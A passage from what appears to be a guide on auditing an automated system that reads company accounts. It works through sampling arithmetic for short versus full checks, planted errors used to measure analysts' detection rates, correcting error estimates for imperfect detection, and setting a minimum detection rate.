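| Confirming reported flaws | 25 | 30 | 12.5 |

Suppose the system misreads a line in the accounts for 2% of companies, and that short checks catch half of these mistakes while full checks catch 80%. In 100 hours, a reviewer could do 400 short checks or 100 full ones. The short checks would have a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake, compared with 80% for the full checks. Short checks are therefore a better use of time for this kind of flaw.

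But short checks can't reveal a debt that the steps never mention, because the analyst opens only the pages that the steps cite. If 2% of figures omit a debt and a full check catches such an omission 80% of the time, the 40 random full checks in a quarter have only a 48% chance of finding one. Over a year, the chance rises to 92%. A single quarter in which nobody finds an omission shouldn't reassure the manager.

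The team fully checks the 20 refinanced companies because a method that relies on old figures is most likely to fail on them. The team excludes these companies when it estimates how common flaws are, since they are not a random sample.

Planted errors should be copied from real mistakes where possible, and should include misread lines for the short checks and omitted debts for the full ones. The team plants them in copies of the figures and keeps a list, so that none ends up in the fund's report. Analysts know that some errors are planted but not which ones. Airports need about 100 planted errors per person for even a rough score, so forty a quarter are too few to rank individual analysts, and the team uses only the combined result.

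Suppose the analysts catch 15 of the 30 errors planted in short checks and find four misread lines among the 400 random figures. They found errors in 1% of the figures but catch only half of the errors, so the corrected estimate is 1% / 0.5 = 2%, or about 60 of the quarter's 3,000 figures. Correcting only the four they found would leave most of the errors in place. They need to find out why the system misread those lines and recheck every figure that the same cause could affect. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, which means changing the system or how people use it rather than overriding single outputs.

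If they find no misread lines, the upper bound on the share of figures with this flaw is about 1.5%, or 45 figures, after correcting for a detection rate of 50%. Catching 15 out of 30 is also consistent with a true detection rate of 33%, which would raise the bound above 2%.

The team should also set a minimum detection rate in advance. If analysts caught only 5 of the 30 planted errors the next quarter, the same 400 short checks would have a 74% chance of finding a misread line, down from 98%. The team should then try giving analysts 30 minutes for each short check before adding more checks, since they may already be rushing. It should keep the longer time only if the detection rate at least doubles.
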